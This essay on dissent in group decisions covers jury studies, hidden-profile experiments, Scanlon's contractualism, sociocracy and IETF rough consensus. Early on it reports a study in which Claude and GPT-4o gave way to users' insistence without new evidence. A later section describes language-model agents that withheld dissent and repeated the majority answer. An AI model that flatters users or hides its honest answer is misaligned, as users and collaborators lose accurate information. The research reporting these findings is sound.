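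To test this, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user makes a contested claim and then insists on a stronger version of it without giving new evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of 198 conversations, and GPT-4o in 81.4 per cent of 100. Claude had good reasons for only 18.4 per cent of its revisions, and GPT-4o for 11.2 per cent. Their average scores were 0.21 for Claude and 0.14 for GPT-4o.

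The study is small, and newer models have since replaced both models it tested. A third of the prompts began with a claim the researchers considered broadly correct, so some shifts towards the user's view may have been reasonable. Coders also counted unclear cases as giving in to pressure, which lowers the reported share of principled revisions. The study tests how models respond to insistence, so it can't show that pooled feedback caused the behaviour.

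Merged value systems should also make disagreement visible. Reporting only that option A wins with an average of 5.8 hides the fact that six people rate it 9 and four rate it 1. Liscio and colleagues imagine a participant, Amber, whose estimated values are far from the consensus. A software agent alerts her to the gap and helps her find out whether it estimated her values wrongly, whether the list of values leaves something out, or whether she really disagrees. Choosing which disagreements to highlight also takes judgement. Endriss (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Measuring Divisiveness of Proposals under Ranked Preferences*, proves that some seemingly mild requirements for identifying a group's most divisive proposals conflict with one another.

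With a full record, the four people in the example could prove that they had lost ten times in a row. They would still have 10 points each, because a record gives them no power to change the eleventh decision.

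## What dissent adds to a group decision

Members of a group disagree when their views differ, and dissent when they act on that difference, such as by objecting, refusing or leaving. Much disagreement never becomes dissent. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) drew on questionnaires in which nearly 3,500 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. reported the verdict they would have given as a "one-person jury". More than a third would have decided against their own jury, yet only about 6 per cent of criminal juries in state courts fail to reach a verdict. Some jurors may have reported the view they held before deliberating, so fewer than a third may still have disagreed at the end. Even so, many probably went along with a verdict they would not have chosen.

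### Objecting, standing aside, blocking and leaving

Forms of dissent differ in how they affect the outcome. In the earlier example, six of the ten people rate option A at 9 and four rate it at 1, everyone rates the compromise C at 6, and the median weights select A. If one of the four records an objection, the group still does A, but the record may matter when the group reviews the decision or makes the next one. Many consensus groups also let a member stand aside, in which case A goes ahead without that member's endorsement and, in some groups, without their help.

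A block by one of the four would change the decision from A to C, the group's next-best option under the median weights. Scores would fall from 9 to 6 for the six and rise from 1 to 6 for the four. Without a compromise like C, a block could leave the group with no decision.

When a member leaves, the group's decision can change. Under the mean weights, the ten choose C over A by 6 to 5.8. If one of the four leaves and the others recalculate the mean, A wins by 6.3 to 6, and for the other three, the chosen option's score falls from 6 to 1.

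The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called leaving an organization "exit" and complaining from inside it "voice". A credible threat to leave can make a complaint more effective. But if leaving is easy, the people who would have complained most forcefully may be the first to go. For example, parents who care a lot about education may move their children out of a bad public school, which then loses the parents most likely to press for improvement.

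The formula for a computed consensus has no input for any of these acts. Disagreement can strongly affect the result, since at p = infinity the furthest members determine it. But two members with identical value systems have the same effect, even if one accepts the result and the other refuses it. An objection can't change the result, because the same reports always give the same answer, apart from ties. A member who wants a different outcome can only submit different numbers. This can work even under the median, as Ben's false score for power showed, so a group that offers no way to object gives its unhappy members a reason to misreport.

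### Dissent as a source of information

One argument for dissent is that it brings out information. This argument assumes that group members know different things relevant to the decision, tend not to share them when they already seem to agree, and look again when someone objects. If these assumptions hold, dissent can improve a decision even when the dissenter is wrong.

Psychologists test this with tasks called hidden profiles, in which members each hold different facts and can identify the best option only by combining them. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three students to choose one of four applicants for an airline pilot job. The full file listed seven strengths and three weaknesses for candidate C, and four strengths and six weaknesses for each rival. In most groups, each member read only six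 of the ten facts about each applicant, which gave C three strengths and three weaknesses and each rival four strengths and two weaknesses. The researchers formed the groups using preferences the students had stated privately, and each group then had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Share that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
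| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 62% |
| All members had read the full file | 19 | 100% |

Groups that started out disagreeing about which wrong candidate to hire found the right one more often than groups that started out agreeing on a wrong one, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Across all the groups with partial files, those that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, while those that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 per cent. One group that agreed from the start chose its candidate without mentioning any facts. The success rate did not depend on whether one member opposed the other two or all three preferred different candidates.

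This result has not held in every experiment. In the 1985 experiment that introduced the task, Garold Stasser and William Titus found that 12 per cent of groups with opposing factions chose the best option, compared with 24 per cent of groups that agreed. The pilot experiment also required unanimous decisions, which let any member block one, so it can't show what an objection achieves when the majority is free to ignore it.

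### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that dissent helps because it makes people consider a question from more angles. Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues tested this in *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (1990). They played 66 students three short lists of words and asked which category they noticed first. The lists began and ended with fruit, so the students named fruit. After each list, the researchers told some students that one person in their group of four had first noticed birds, and told others that three people had. Students who repeatedly heard about a lone dissenter later recalled 60 per cent of the words. Those who heard nothing about other people's answers recalled 48 per cent, and those who repeatedly heard that a majority differed from them recalled 39 per cent. Hearing about a dissenter only once had no clear effect.

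The experiment suggests that a persistent minority can change how carefully people pay attention, though remembering more words is not the same as making a better decision. A group might hope to get this benefit without real conflict by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue the other side. Nemeth describes two tests of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, people in groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award for pain and suffering. All the participants favoured a low award, and scripted messages from a supposed fellow member argued for a high one. Participants who believed this was the person's real opinion thought about both sides. Those who knew the experimenter had asked the person to argue for a high award produced more thoughts in defence of their own position.

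The other test ruled out the simple explanation that devil's advocates are less effective because they may not believe what they argue. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the assigned position, using the same scripted arguments each time. Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones. Nemeth argues that people engage differently with someone playing a part because they can't persuade that person to change position.

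Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found the technique improves group decisions. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups of three that divided money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups became less inclined to persist with a losing course when their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. An assigned critic may therefore help a group use the disagreement it already has, even if the role can't replace real disagreement.

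### Do majorities listen when they don't have to?

In 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed states to convict people of serious crimes on jury votes such as ten to two. Justice White expected majorities to hear the minority out before outvoting it. Justice Douglas, dissenting, expected debate to stop once the majority had enough votes. (The Court has required unanimity in such cases since 2020.) Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington tested these predictions in *Inside the Jury* (1983). They showed a filmed re-enactment of a real murder trial to 69 mock juries, made up of 828 people from Massachusetts jury pools. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar and claimed self-defence. A third of the juries needed all twelve votes for a verdict, a third needed ten, and the rest needed eight. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, reprints the results.

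| Votes needed | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | No verdict | Average minutes of deliberation | Average number of jurors opposed to the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 13 | 7 | 3 | 138 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 103 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 1 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 75 | 2.89 |

The way the juries deliberated supports Douglas. Members of small factions spoke more when the verdict had to be unanimous, as Moss notes in *Book Review* (1984), another review of the study. Juries that had to be unanimous made 27 per cent of their requests for further instructions and 25 per cent of their spoken corrections of errors after eight jurors had agreed, when the eight-vote rule would have let those eight end the discussion. In more than 30 per cent of these juries, the final verdict differed from the one the eight had favoured.

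The verdicts are harder to interpret. Hastie and colleagues' legal experts thought second-degree murder was correct and first-degree murder was untenable. If they were right, only juries without a unanimity rule made the worst error. Saltzburg replies that reasonable jurors could have reached any verdict, including not guilty. The experts may have favoured second-degree murder because the real trial ended that way, and such verdicts may be common because unanimous juries have to compromise.

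The ten-vote juries also happened to start with more jurors who favoured first-degree murder (28 per cent, against 21 per cent in the unanimous juries), and the numbers are small. Among juries where at least four people began with that view, four out of ten convicted of first-degree murder under the ten-vote rule and none out of five under unanimity. If the rule made no difference, all four convictions would fall among the ten-vote juries by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The study is therefore better evidence that the power to block gets dissenters a hearing than that it makes verdicts more accurate.

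### When members keep their dissent to themselves

A discussion can't benefit from an objection that nobody voices. Researchers can't easily record what people privately think during a discussion, but they can question a language model separately after every round. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld* to study when a team of models can recover from a wrong majority.

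In their mathematical model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees withholds its own answer with probability c and states the majority's answer instead. It then adopts that answer privately with probability a. Agents that state their own answers may reconsider when they see others dissent, and γ (gamma) is the net rate at which this moves them towards the right answer. If almost everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by about:

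1 + (1 − c)γ − ca

The share grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that c must be below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, c* is about 0.55, so a correct minority can win the team over only if agents withhold their dissent less than 55 per cent of the time. If agents never came to believe the answers they stated insincerely, a would be zero and c* would be 1. Withholding dissent would then slow the recovery but not prevent it, unless agents withheld it every time.

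Mansuri and colleagues tested nine language models, in teams of five, on a hidden-profile task about hiring. Some teams were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, some were told to value agreement, and some got no special instructions. Pressure to agree raised the rate of withholding, and discussion helped less the further that rate rose above a team's critical rate. The same pattern appeared on two of three other sets of problems. On the third, the estimated critical rate was zero, so the paper's model predicted no recovery, yet discussion still helped.

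The researchers also replaced every public answer from four of the models with the majority's, and discussion then brought almost no gain. Replacing public answers with private ones increased the gain only for GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private. Speaking up isn't always enough, because models that reasoned step by step were quicker to adopt the majority's answer as their own and mainly shared evidence for the answer they already favoured. Switching the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

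The measure of withheld dissent counts any agent that moves to the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the previous round, even if new evidence changed its mind. Some of these cases may therefore be persuasion rather than withheld dissent.

### Questions of fact and conflicts of value

The pilot task and the language-model tasks had right answers by design, and everyone in a team had the same aim. In the pilot experiment, each student in a successful group entered a raffle for music vouchers. Toma and Butera, in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, point out that members of real groups often have competitive motives as well. When members' values conflict, they have a reason to withhold facts that might help the other side.

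More information wouldn't settle every conflict. The ten people who choose between A, B and C agree on all the scores and differ only in their weights, so the four have no hidden fact that would prove the six wrong. Their dissent could still make the six notice how badly A serves the minority, or prompt someone to think of a compromise like C. Nemeth found that sincere dissent produces more solutions, which is encouraging, but the management problem in that experiment didn't set members' values against each other.

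The compensation case and the murder trial come closer, because the right price for pain and the line between murder and manslaughter are partly matters of judgement. Juries that choose between a death sentence and life imprisonment come closer still. *War and Peace in the Jury Room* (Sundby, 2011) uses jurors' accounts to study how majorities in these cases persuade hold-outs to change their votes. A juror who gives way may have found the majority's reasons convincing or may have tired of resisting, and the unanimous vote doesn't show which.

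### Correcting a mistaken picture of someone's values

Another argument for dissent applies even when the decision has no right answer. A group that combines its members' values often works from estimates of those values. An estimate can be wrong, and the person it describes is often best placed to notice, but they can correct it only if they can see and contest it. This argument depends on what the person values, not on whose values are better.

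Liscio and colleagues imagine an online debate about COVID-19 rules among citizens, health workers, transit authorities and small businesses. The estimated values of one participant, Amber, differ from society's. Depending on the cause of the gap, the organisers may need to revise the list of values or change how they combine everyone's value systems, or the software may need to ask Amber why she supported a particular proposal or get better at processing a minority language. Liscio and colleagues want people to take part in these corrections and call for "explicit dissent channels" where people can question the results.

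Many residents in the Súdwest-Fryslân energy consultation would probably have objected if they had seen the nearly empty tables of scores that Lera-Leri and colleagues merged on their behalf.

A dissent channel corrects errors only for people who use it. Highly educated residents were more likely to take part in the consultation. If they are also more likely to check their entries, their estimates will improve while other people's stay wrong. Organisers could reduce this bias by also asking a random sample of participants to check theirs. Correcting Amber's entry makes the data more accurate, but organisers should be more cautious if she asks for a different p, because changing p after seeing the result means choosing the rule by its outcome.

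### Dissent and legitimacy

A decision is legitimate if members have good reason to accept it as binding even when they dislike it. A fair chance to object can be part of that reason, and members' silence can count as consent only if they were able to object.

Liscio and colleagues apply this to value inference, arguing that people should consent to the process and be able to question its results. They also draw on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin for a broader idea of consent, which depends on whether an action fits a person's values as well as whether the person gave permission. This makes a dissent channel more important, because if a system inferred Amber's consent from a mistaken estimate of her values, it would also be mistaken about whether she had consented.

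Liscio and colleagues stress that people must believe the procedure is fair, but the argument also requires that an objection can lead to a change. A complaints box that nobody reads might make members feel better about a decision without giving them any more reason to accept it.

Evidence from the mock juries is mixed on how dissent affects acceptance of a verdict. Jurors who didn't need unanimity considered their deliberations less careful and less serious than jurors who did. But according to Saltzburg, confidence in the verdict was highest under the ten-vote rule, where even the outvoted jurors, about 37 people, were more confident in the verdict than jurors on unanimous juries were in theirs. Saltzburg also worries that the public will have less confidence in a conviction if as many as four jurors openly say the defendant is not guilty. That loss of confidence matters, but hiding the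 split would prevent it only by concealing a reason for doubt.

### Delay, polarisation, hold-outs and bad faith

Dissent takes time. Juries that had to be unanimous deliberated for almost twice as long as those that needed eight votes. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two ways of building dissent into 25 planning groups. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which someone also argues for a counter-proposal, but they took longer to finish a plan. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that dissent improved decisions mainly by making discussion more intensive, so some of this delay is unavoidable. A deadline can limit the delay, but the group must also decide what happens when time runs out. If the default is to change nothing, anyone who prefers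 the status quo can gain by prolonging the debate.

The evidence on polarisation is more mixed. Nemeth accepts that dissent causes conflict and dislike. But the mock juries were more combative when they didn't have to be unanimous, perhaps because large factions had no reason to win over their last few opponents. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite research in which groups with dissent moved less towards extreme positions than groups that agreed from the start.

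A hold-out can prevent a group from reaching a decision. Three of the 23 mock juries that had to be unanimous failed to reach a verdict, compared with one of the other 46. But the questionnaires from real jurors suggest that dissenters give way far more often than they hold out. Reichelt notes in *Standing Alone* that courts have increasingly investigated jury deliberations when there is a hold-out and someone alleges misconduct. These inquiries may expose a juror who refuses to deliberate, but they can also put pressure on one who sincerely disagrees.

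Some dissent is in bad faith. A member may object only to win a concession, or may dispute an estimate to shift the merged values toward their own. Even the suspicion of bad faith can do harm, because members who think an objection is tactical may stop considering it. Similarly, in Nemeth's experiments, the same arguments lost their benefit once people knew that someone had been asked to make them.

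A group can ask dissenters for more justification when their dissent does more harm to others. Recording an objection does the other members almost no harm, so they don't need proof that it is sincere. The group can check a request to correct an estimate against what the person chose and wrote. But if one of the four people blocks A, each of the six loses 3 points even with C available, so the six can fairly ask for reasons they can assess.

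## When a member may reasonably reject an agreement

A group that asks dissenters for reasons needs a way to tell when those reasons are good enough. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposes a test in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it breaks principles "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The theory concerns what individuals owe one another, but a group can apply the same test to its agreements.

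### Scanlon's argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains the theory in detail. The central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To respect people as capable of judging reasons, we must act on principles that we can justify to each of them.
2. We can justify a principle to each person only if nobody could reasonably reject it.
3. Someone can reasonably reject a principle if there is an alternative to which no single person would have as strong an objection.
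4. So we must act on principles to which nobody has an objection of that kind.

In the earlier group of ten, six people rate option A at 9 and four rate it at 1, while everyone rates the compromise C at 6. Suppose the ratings measure how well each person's life would go, and a point means the same for everyone. Scanlon's test applies to general principles, so suppose the group is considering a standing rule of always choosing A. Each of the four would be 5 points better off under C, and each of the six would be 3 points worse off. The four can therefore reasonably reject A. The six, if they are reasonable, will withdraw their objection to C once they see that the four have a stronger objection to A. This comparison doesn't add up gains and losses across people, so C would also win if the majority had 96 people instead of six.

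People can object only on their own behalf, but their objections needn't be about their well-being. Someone can reject a principle that assigns burdens by race, even if a random draw would impose the same burdens, because the principle fails to respect their status as a person. Impersonal values don't count as grounds for rejection. *In Praise of Lumpen Humanity* (Munoz-Dardé, 2019) gives natural beauty and cultural goods as examples. A resident of Súdwest-Fryslân could object that a wind farm would spoil the view from their home, but not that the landscape is better in itself without turbines. Some residents who cited nature and landscape in the energy consultation may have been making the second objection. Scanlon accepts that what we owe to each other isn't the whole of morality, so a group may need to consider impersonal values separately.

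### How the test differs from consent and from a veto

Actual consent depends on what people say or do, whereas Scanlon's test depends on what they could reasonably reject. Torture is wrong even if nobody objects to it. Likewise, if the four let the group choose A because they were tired of arguing, they would have consented to something they could reasonably have rejected.

An agreement can also fail the test even if everyone could accept it, because someone could still reasonably reject it. Scanlon's reason, in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982), was that a self-sacrificing person might willingly accept a heavy burden that they would have been entitled to refuse.

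A bare veto requires no reasons. One of the six could veto C in the hope of getting A, and that veto would count as much as a veto from one of the four. It would fail Scanlon's test, because a loss of 3 points is a weaker objection than a loss of 5. But unlike a veto, the test requires somebody to judge how strong each objection is.

### One heavy loss against many small gains

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a choice between treating one person, Blue, who faces 100 days of pain, and treating others who each face 10. Adding up the days of pain prevented favours the others whenever there are more than ten of them. Comparing objections one by one always favours Blue, because nobody else faces more than 10 days. Parfit thinks most people would not accept that eleven others are enough to outweigh Blue, and might even side with Blue however many others there were.

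In Scanlon's example, electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of Jones, a worker in a television station's transmitter room, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. If missing fifteen minutes of football were a ten-thousandth as bad as Jones's extra hour of pain, adding up the harms would favour waiting once there were more than 10,000 viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as strong as his.

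Most philosophers who discuss the case seem to agree that Jones should be rescued. In *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubts, perhaps jokingly, that this conviction is widely shared. Agreement about Jones is weak evidence for contractualism, because many rule consequentialists, who favour whichever general rules have the best results, would rescue him too.

### When numbers seem to matter

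Some other cases count against one-by-one comparison. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* discusses one from John Taurek. A lifeguard can reach only one of two rocks before the tide covers them. Five swimmers are on one rock and one is on the other. All six have the same objection to being left to drown, and none of the five can object that four others would die too, because those deaths happen to other people. Tossing a coin gives everyone an even chance, so it seems the only principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Yet most people think the lifeguard should save the five.

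One reply is that a lifeguard who tosses a coin ignores four of the five swimmers. If there were one person on each rock, their claims would balance. If the lifeguard still tosses a coin when there are five on one rock, each of the four additional swimmers can complain that their presence made no difference, so their claims should break the tie. Critics, including Michael Otsuka, answer that an additional swimmer's claim tips the balance only in combination with someone else's, so the reply brings back the adding up of claims that contractualists wanted to avoid.

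A tie-break also doesn't help when the objections are unequal. The table lists three of Parfit's examples of a choice between favouring Blue and helping many others.

| | If we favour Blue | If we help the others | Blue's loss if we help the others | Each other person's loss if we favour Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue faces 100 days of pain, the others 10 | Blue 0, others 10 | Blue 100, others 0 | 100 days | 10 days |
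| Everyone faces 100 days of pain | Blue 0, others 100 | Everyone 90 | 90 days | 10 days |
| Everyone will die at 30 | Blue lives to 70, others to 30 | Everyone lives to 35 | 35 years | 5 years |

Comparing objections one by one favours Blue in every row, even if there are a million others. Parfit thinks this is clearly wrong in the last two rows, where Blue starts out no worse off than anyone else. In his view, Blue has a special claim in the first row because Blue would be so much worse off, not because Blue's loss is the largest. Parfit would let people combine their objections, but give more weight to objections from people who are worse off.

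These repairs can conflict. When the only compromise available was the weaker one, which everyone rated at 5, each of the four would lose 4 points under A and each of the six would lose 4 under C. The objections are equally strong, but two of the six have no one among the four to balance them, so the swimmers' tie-break favours A. Parfit's approach favours C if a point for the four, who would be worst off under A, counts for more than 1.5 times as much as a point for the six.

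Van Gils, in a thesis on this problem, considers another repair, the Relevance View, which lets small claims add up only if each is serious enough compared with the largest. Missing some football is never relevant to Jones's agony, so the view preserves Scanlon's verdict about him. But it works only when at most two groups compete. If some people would die, some would lose a leg and some a finger, the lost fingers might be relevant to the lost legs but not to the deaths. Van Gils recommends a different solution that handles any number of groups, though it can't justify Scanlon's verdict about Jones.

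Risk creates a further difficulty. *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (Fried, 2015) argues that almost everything people do imposes some risk of serious harm on others. If small benefits to many people could never justify a serious harm to one, nobody could justifiably drive a car. Some contractualists reply that we should discount each person's objection by the probability of harm, so a one-in-a-million risk of death may be acceptable in exchange for using the roads. But if a million people each run that risk, about one of them will die, and discounting gives that death little weight merely because nobody knows in advance whose it will be.

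### Whether "reasonable" assumes what it should prove

Critics also say the theory is circular. Anyone can reasonably reject a principle that permits wrong acts, so we would have to know which acts are wrong before we could apply the test. Contractualists reply that "it is wrong" isn't an admissible objection. An objection must concern how the principle treats a person, and whether the principle is wrong then depends on how such objections compare.

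This answers the charge of strict circularity but leaves a lot to judgement. According to a review titled *What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon*, Scanlon acknowledges that the test might seem empty, because utilitarians would also say that nobody could reasonably reject their principles. If 96 people preferred A and four preferred C, a utilitarian could call it unreasonable to make the 96 give up 288 points so that the four can gain 20. Scanlon's test gives a different result only because it bars people from combining their objections, and that restriction needs its own defence.

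People might also disagree reasonably about which principles to adopt. Adams (2001) points out that if two complete sets of principles are both reasonable, and adopting one means rejecting the other, it seems that both can be reasonably rejected. The comparison in the third step of the argument avoids this deadlock in principle, because if people can rank all the objections by strength, at least one option's strongest objection will be no stronger than any other option's. But the members have to agree on the ranking, and people who disagree about values may well disagree about that too.

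### Whether rejection protects the status quo

If a group makes a change only when no one has grounds to object, people who benefit from the present arrangement have an advantage. Suppose the ten already follow A and are considering a move to C. If only losses from the present position count as grounds, each of the six can object to the move because they would lose 3 points, but the four cannot object to staying with A because they would lose nothing.

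Scanlon's test instead compares objections to a principle with objections to the alternatives, and keeping A is one of the alternatives. The four can object to keeping A even if it has been the rule for years.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggests that any principle about aid to the poor may demand too much from the point of view of the affluent or give too little from the point of view of the destitute. If what is reasonable depends partly on a person's own point of view, every principle may have someone who can reasonably reject it. In practice, the affluent would then keep their money. Contractualists can say that the destitute have the stronger objection, but that answer conflicts with the idea that each person's point of view partly determines what is reasonable for them.

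### Distance from a view and strength of a complaint

The egalitarian consensus gives the most influence to whoever holds the most extreme views, even if the decision hardly affects them. Reasonable rejection also gives priority to the member with the greatest objection, but this is determined by the strength of their complaint rather than by how extreme their views are.

Two residents may have identical weights and scores, though only one lives next to a proposed wind turbine. The formula treats them alike, but Scanlon's test gives the neighbour a stronger objection because the noise would affect that person's life much more. A third resident who lives far away but gives nearly all the weight to nature and landscape would have only a weak personal complaint.

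The contrast disappears if a group measures complaints by members' own ratings. Suppose one of the six raises their weight on the first value from 0.9 to 0.98. Their rating of A rises from 9 to 9.8, and their apparent loss under C rises from 3 to 3.8, although both options would affect them as before. Scanlon rejected such a measure in *Preference and Urgency* (1975). Caring more about building a monument to their god than about eating properly doesn't give someone as strong a claim to help with the monument as a hungry person has to food. To keep extreme views from gaining extra influence, a group therefore has to judge complaints by a standard that other members can accept.

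### Consent in sociocracy

Sociocracy, a way of running organisations through small teams called circles, requires members to give reasons when they object. The company Endenburg Elektrotechniek has practised it since the 1970s, according to Sociocracy.info's *History and Philosophy*. In the process taught by the organisation Sociocracy For All, someone presents a proposal and answers questions, everyone reacts briefly, and the facilitator asks whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the circle has consented. Members can consent to a proposal they don't like if it falls within their "range of tolerance".

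An objection must give reasons to think the proposal would harm the circle's aim. If a bakery's aim is to bake and sell healthy bread, for example, a worker could object to selling frozen products. Sociocracy For All's *Integrating objections in sociocracy* recommends three responses to an objection. If a member fears that a $500 fee will drive people away, the circle can lower it to $300, try it for two months instead of six, or track membership and review the fee if numbers fall by more than an agreed amount.

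Unlike Scanlon's, these objections concern a shared aim rather than the objector's own burdens. If a new schedule made one baker start at three every morning, the baker would have a strong personal complaint. Under a strict reading of the rule, that complaint would count only if the schedule also harmed the bakery's work. Practice varies, and Transition Network's *Shared governance and working with consent* also accepts objections that a proposal disrespects the limits of the people it affects, though not objections based on personal preference.

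Practitioners also disagree about who should judge an objection. Sociocracy 3.0's *The Principle of Consent*, part of a guide to practices adapted from sociocracy, recommends testing whether each argument qualifies as an objection, so that nobody can block a decision through rank or preference alone. It also allows a group to leave a proposal unchanged after considering a valid objection, if the change would do more harm than good. Sociocracy.info's *Objections* agrees that members must argue their objections, but warns that asking whether an objection is "allowed" shifts attention from the proposal to the objector's character and motives. It adds that groups rarely examine why people consent. The warning about testing objections is fair, because a majority could use the test to dismiss inconvenient ones, but without any test a member could block a proposal with a bad argument.

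Sociocracy lets members challenge the status quo. Decisions have review dates, and Sociocracy 3.0's *Objections* lets people object to existing agreements as well as proposals. Evidence on how well this works is limited. *Construction Principles and Design Rules in the Case of Circular Design* reports tests of a circular design process in more than 30 organisations, but its conclusions are about how to design organisations, not whether consent treats objectors better than voting does.

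### Rough consensus among internet engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has no formal membership, so it can't easily hold votes. Its working groups look for "rough consensus" instead. In *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282), Resnick (2014) explains that a group must address every objection but need not accommodate it by changing the proposal. To address an objection, the group has to understand it, consider it properly and be able to explain why it doesn't justify a change.

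Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsier than protocol Y. The others agree, but reply that they have working code similar to X and that Y is untested. If the chair judges that they have truly considered the objection, the group can go ahead with X even if the engineer still objects. The engineer is entitled to an explanation and can appeal.

Two examples show how little the number of people on each side is supposed to matter. In one, a hundred people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the other, a handful of experts choose a well-tested algorithm over a colleague's new one, and the colleague recruits a hundred people to demand the new one. If none of them replies when the chair asks for their reasons, the chair can declare rough consensus for the well-tested algorithm despite their opposition.

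Resnick also warns chairs not to mistake exhaustion for agreement. If objectors give up while a real technical problem remains, or if two sides agree to ignore each other's objections, the group still has to deal with the problems. Chairs should ask who can't live with a proposal rather than whether everyone is happy with it.

*Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft revision, comes closer to Scanlon. The IETF has not adopted it. The draft allows a group to override a well-founded objection only if the alternatives have worse weaknesses. The chair must name those alternatives, which always include deferring the decision, and explain the judgement. The draft says that groups should generally prefer the option with the weakest objections, even if another has wider support. They should also prefer an option that gives everyone a useful result to one that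 serves some people perfectly and severely harms others. A chair who followed this advice with the ten people would probably choose C over A.

The IETF's approach depends heavily on the chair, who must judge both the objections and the replies. That judgment is easier when the question is whether a protocol will congest a network than when people disagree about how much two values matter. The draft also lets a group reopen a settled decision only when it has new information. This prevents people from endlessly repeating the same arguments, but it makes a poor decision harder to challenge than it is under sociocracy, which reviews decisions regularly.

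### A minimum acceptable level on each value

Another approach represents what members can accept with a set of minimum levels. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, describe an agent, human or artificial, that has a threshold for every value. When a group requires an action, the agent compares the action's score on each value with the threshold:

- If the action meets every threshold, the requirement is strongly acceptable.
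- If it meets none, the requirement is strongly unacceptable.
- If it meets some but not others, the requirement is weakly acceptable.

In a weighted sum, a high score on one value can make up for a low score on another, but the thresholds prevent this. Option A scores 10 on the first value and 0 on the second, yet each of the six people gives it a total of 9. If the same people required at least 3 on each value, A would fail on the second. C, which scores 6 on both, would be strongly acceptable to everyone.

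But the middle category is very broad. With a threshold of 3 on each value, A is weakly acceptable to all ten people, including the four who rate it at 1. An action that meets nineteen thresholds out of twenty gets the same label as one that meets a single threshold. If every option meets the threshold for one value on the list, no option can be strongly unacceptable.

The model also compares a group's rules with the agent's own. A group's rules are strongly unacceptable if they forbid something the agent considers a duty, but only weakly unacceptable if they require something the agent considers forbidden. A pacifist facing conscription would find that distinction odd, because being required to fight would count as only weakly unacceptable unless the model also treated refusing to fight as a duty.

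Sileno and Zurek describe the model as a sketch informed by contractualism, and leave procedures to later work. The model contains no comparison between people, which is central to Scanlon's theory. Agents also don't have to justify their thresholds, so someone who demanded a perfect score on every value could find fault with almost anything. Even sincere thresholds can conflict. If the six required at least 7 on the first value and the four required at least 7 on the second, none of the three options would satisfy everyone. The model can represent this conflict but not resolve it, because whose minimum should be lowered depends on each side's reasons.

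## Voting rules that let minorities block an option

Judging whether each objection is reasonable takes time, and members may not trust anyone to do it. A group can instead let members block an option without giving reasons, with the voting rule setting how many people must object. One person is enough under unanimity, while majority rule requires at least half the group. Newer rules fall between these two and give larger minorities more blocking power.

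### The case for unanimity

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that a unanimity rule lets through only reforms that leave nobody worse off. If a public project is worth more than it costs, the cost can be divided so that every taxpayer benefits, and a parliament that needed everyone's agreement would have to look for such a division.

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock built on this argument in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), which asks what voting rule a person would choose for a group before knowing what it will have to decide. The person weighs two expected costs. The first is the harm that may come from group decisions the person opposes. According to the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, this cost falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity because nobody accepts a harm they can prevent. The second is the cost of the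 time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, which rises as more people have to agree. If this were the only cost, dictatorship would be the most efficient rule, as *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a group of ten.

| People who must agree | Expected cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
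|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

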